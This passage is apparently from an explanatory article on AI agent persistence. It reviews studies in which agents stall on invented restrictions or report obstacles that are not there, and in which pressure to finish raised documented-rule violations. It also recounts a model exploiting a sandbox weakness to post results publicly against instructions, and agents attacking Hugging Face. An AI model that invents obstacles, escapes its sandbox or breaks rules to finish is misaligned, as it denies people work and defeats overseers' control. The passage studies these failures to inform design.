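| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 57% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54% | 41% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 38% | 31% |
| Grok 4.6 | 50% | 28% | 24% |

Several of these models were only weeks old, and even the best left more than a third of the problems unresolved. Some of Astra's lead may come from its harness, which differed from the one the other five shared. Astra and DeepSeek recognised the same share of problems in time, but DeepSeek more often failed to act. In about half of the failures across all six models, the agent had obtained the main facts before the deadline.

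Sometimes the agent did not come back to a task. Gemini noticed that an inspection and a pickup overlapped and tried to ask about it on day 10, when nobody was available. It could have asked by day 15, and the deadline was not until day 22, but it never tried again.

In other cases the agent invented a reason to wait. After an office rejected its request for a rent review, Qwen guessed that a record was missing and saved a note to try again once the record arrived. Five days later it reported that it was still waiting, although the office had never asked for such a record. Zhang and colleagues attribute 19% of the failures they classified to restrictions the agent had imposed on itself, 21% to a failure to take or adjust an available action, and 30% to missing or unconnected information. They did not have enough evidence to identify the cause of another 21%.

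Agents were much better at resuming a task when someone told them what was missing. Five of the models received 99 correction requests in total, each naming the fault while there was still time to fix it. They followed up on every request and succeeded in 91 cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reminder would also help. They took two stalled tasks, one from Gemini and one from DeepSeek, and continued each from a saved point three times with each of two reminders. A general reminder to review unfinished work never led to a suitable action. A more specific one, which mentioned following up, retrying after a restriction had been lifted and trying another permitted approach, led to a suitable action once on each task.

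Only DeepSeek's attempt succeeded. In Gemini's attempt, the agent asked its question on day 22, the deadline, and carried out the agreed solution on day 27. The remaining work took five days, so the reminder would have had to prompt the question by day 17. Twelve attempts are too few to say how often reminders work, but they show that an agent can resume a task and still miss the deadline.

An agent that is waiting because of a mistaken belief may need a correction more than a reminder. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-Max a false note that it was not allowed to contact anyone. The model made a permitted inquiry in only 5 of 60 trials with the false note, but in all 60 after they corrected it. When contact really was forbidden, the model made no attempt in 360 trials, so the correction did not make it ignore real rules.

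### Switching too early or too late

All these tests treat stopping early as a failure. Testing whether an agent also persists too long requires a task in which switching is sometimes right. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave five models a text version of Eleanor Holton's game, in which players filled nets with crab, fish or octopus and lost their catch if they switched.

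On each turn, a program simulates future offers to calculate the value of abandonment, which is how much better it would be to switch than to continue. A player's indifference point is the value of abandonment at which it is equally likely to switch or continue. For an ideal player, this is 0. A player with an indifference point of 3 holds on too long, because it is still as likely to continue as to switch when switching is better by 3. A player with a negative indifference point switches too early.

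| Player | Average indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.7 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.7 | 20.1 |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, switched once in each of 10 games and never in the other 30. It switched too rarely to calculate an indifference point, which would in theory be infinite. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to behave like people, was the only player that switched too early.

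Players with similar indifference points can still perform differently. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people but filled fewer nets, partly because it picked the best alternative less often when it switched. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to people on every measure, though its training data may have included the published human data.

Molinaro and colleagues tested models from 2025 and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the figures may not hold for current systems. They also tested GPT-5.4 on another task, in which players choose potions and work out the recipes. The model chose the same potion as on the previous trial 84% of the time, compared with 54% for people, and tended to repeat itself even when its recipe was wrong.

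In PushBench, the same model stopped early in 21 of 36 tasks. An agent can therefore quit one kind of task too soon and stay with another too long. A general instruction to be more persistent might help with the first problem but make the second worse.

### When the rules leave no way to finish

Developers often instruct agents to keep going, because this improves results on long tasks. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines how such instructions affect agents that cannot complete a task without breaking a documented rule. In all three of the study's tasks, the right course was to stop, report the problem and leave everything the rule protected intact. In one condition, the harness told the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and repeated the message up to six times if the agent tried to stop.

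These messages raised the share of runs with a violation from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. The share rose for every model, including the one commercial model, where it went from zero to 27.1%.

The user's behaviour also affected how often agents broke the rule. For the other three models, whose weights are public, the messages had raised violations from 38.9% to 68.8%. The rate was 65.3% when a scripted user expressed trust and told the agent to carry on, but 41.7% when the user asked whether the agent was confident in its last action, and why. The questions contained no hint about the rule and did not lower the agent's results on a separate test of capability.

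Lee and colleagues tested only three tasks, all with scripted users and all chosen so that finishing meant breaking a rule. The results do not show how often persistence causes violations in ordinary work, because that depends on how often finishing a task conflicts with a rule.

Suppose that one task in 100 cannot be finished within the rules, and that instructions to persist raise the completion rate of the other 99 by 10 percentage points. For every 100 tasks, the instructions would lead to about 9.9 more completions and 0.29 more violations. They would be worthwhile only if the harm from one violation were less than the benefit of about 34 completed tasks. That may be true of tidying files, but probably not of deleting records that a court has ordered someone to keep.

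Lee and colleagues connect their findings with two incidents at OpenAI. In one, according to their summary of an account OpenAI published in July 2026, the company gave a long-running model a benchmark on training a small language model quickly and told it to post its results only in an internal channel. But the instructions in the benchmark's documentation were to submit results to a public code repository. The model followed the documentation, found a weakness in the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), and submitted its results publicly.

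In the other incident, that same month, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face while working on security tasks, some of which no model had ever solved.

Lee and colleagues see both as cases of a persistent agent meeting a goal it could not reach within the rules. This is true of the first case only if the goal was to submit publicly, which the model could not do without breaking a rule. OpenAI had asked it only to post to the internal channel. It could have done that and then reported that the documentation said something else. OpenAI's model had also acquired its persistence in training, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that such training works in the same way as the messages in their experiment.

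### What designers can do

The evidence for the main design measures is uneven.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| External record of progress | Tested, with large gains in PushBench |
| Test of completion | Tested, with smaller and less consistent gains |
| Questions about the basis for each action | Tested with scripted users, with fewer violations |
| Explicit release conditions | Proposed |
| Accepting a stop instruction or a report of impossibility as a proper end | Proposed |

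An external record works best if it contains more than a count. Qwen's note about the missing record preserved a mistake, and each new day's conversation began with that note. A better note would have separated what the office said from what Qwen had guessed, and given a date for checking whether Qwen still needed to wait. The record should also show which steps are complete. In 69 cases in OptionWorld, most of them Gemini's, agents repeated operations they had already finished.

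Keeping a record may also reduce violations. Lee and colleagues asked three models to write down what they were doing and what each decision was based on. With no user present, the violation rate fell from 51.4% to 35.4%. The rate for the same models was 25.0% when a user questioned them. One model did not improve, although it wrote the notes in every run.

A completion test can stop an agent from claiming success too soon, but only if completion can be checked. A program can count accepted files more easily than it can decide whether a report is good enough. PushBench's gate had no exit for an impossible task. If a project had contained only 90 matching files, an agent looking for 100 would have had to continue until it ran out of steps. This is close to Rao and Georgeff's blind commitment, and the repeated messages in Lee and colleagues' experiment put similar pressure on the agent.

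A designer could avoid this by stating the release conditions along with the goal. Xu and colleagues propose that a task specify what counts as valid completion, and that a continuing responsibility also have criteria for ending or renewing it. If Ana handed her claim to an agent, she could tell it to stop when the deposit arrives, when the deadline has passed or when nobody can pay it any longer, and to ask her before spending more than a set amount.

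The agent would still need good grounds for deciding that a condition holds. In the travel-planning test, failing to find a valid itinerary did not prove that none existed. An agent could therefore distinguish "I have not found a way" from "there is no way" in its report, and list what it has tried, so that someone else could decide whether more effort was worthwhile.

Whether agents make such reports may depend on how developers score them. PushBench counts every early stop as a failure, which is reasonable because its tasks were designed to be achievable. But a developer who trained an agent only on achievable tasks would reward it for never giving up. If one task in five were impossible within the rules, and a clear report of this counted as a success, an agent that never stopped could score at most 80%. An agent that gave up too easily would lose points on the achievable tasks.

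A stop instruction can be treated the same way. On Cohen and Levesque's account, the goal of an agent working for someone depends on that person still wanting it, so the agent has no reason to continue once the person withdraws the request. The experiments on persistence did not test this case. Lee and colleagues' scripted users never told the agent to stop, and PushBench had no user who changed their mind. A direct test would give an agent the same messages about finishing, have the user cancel the task halfway, and record what the agent does next.
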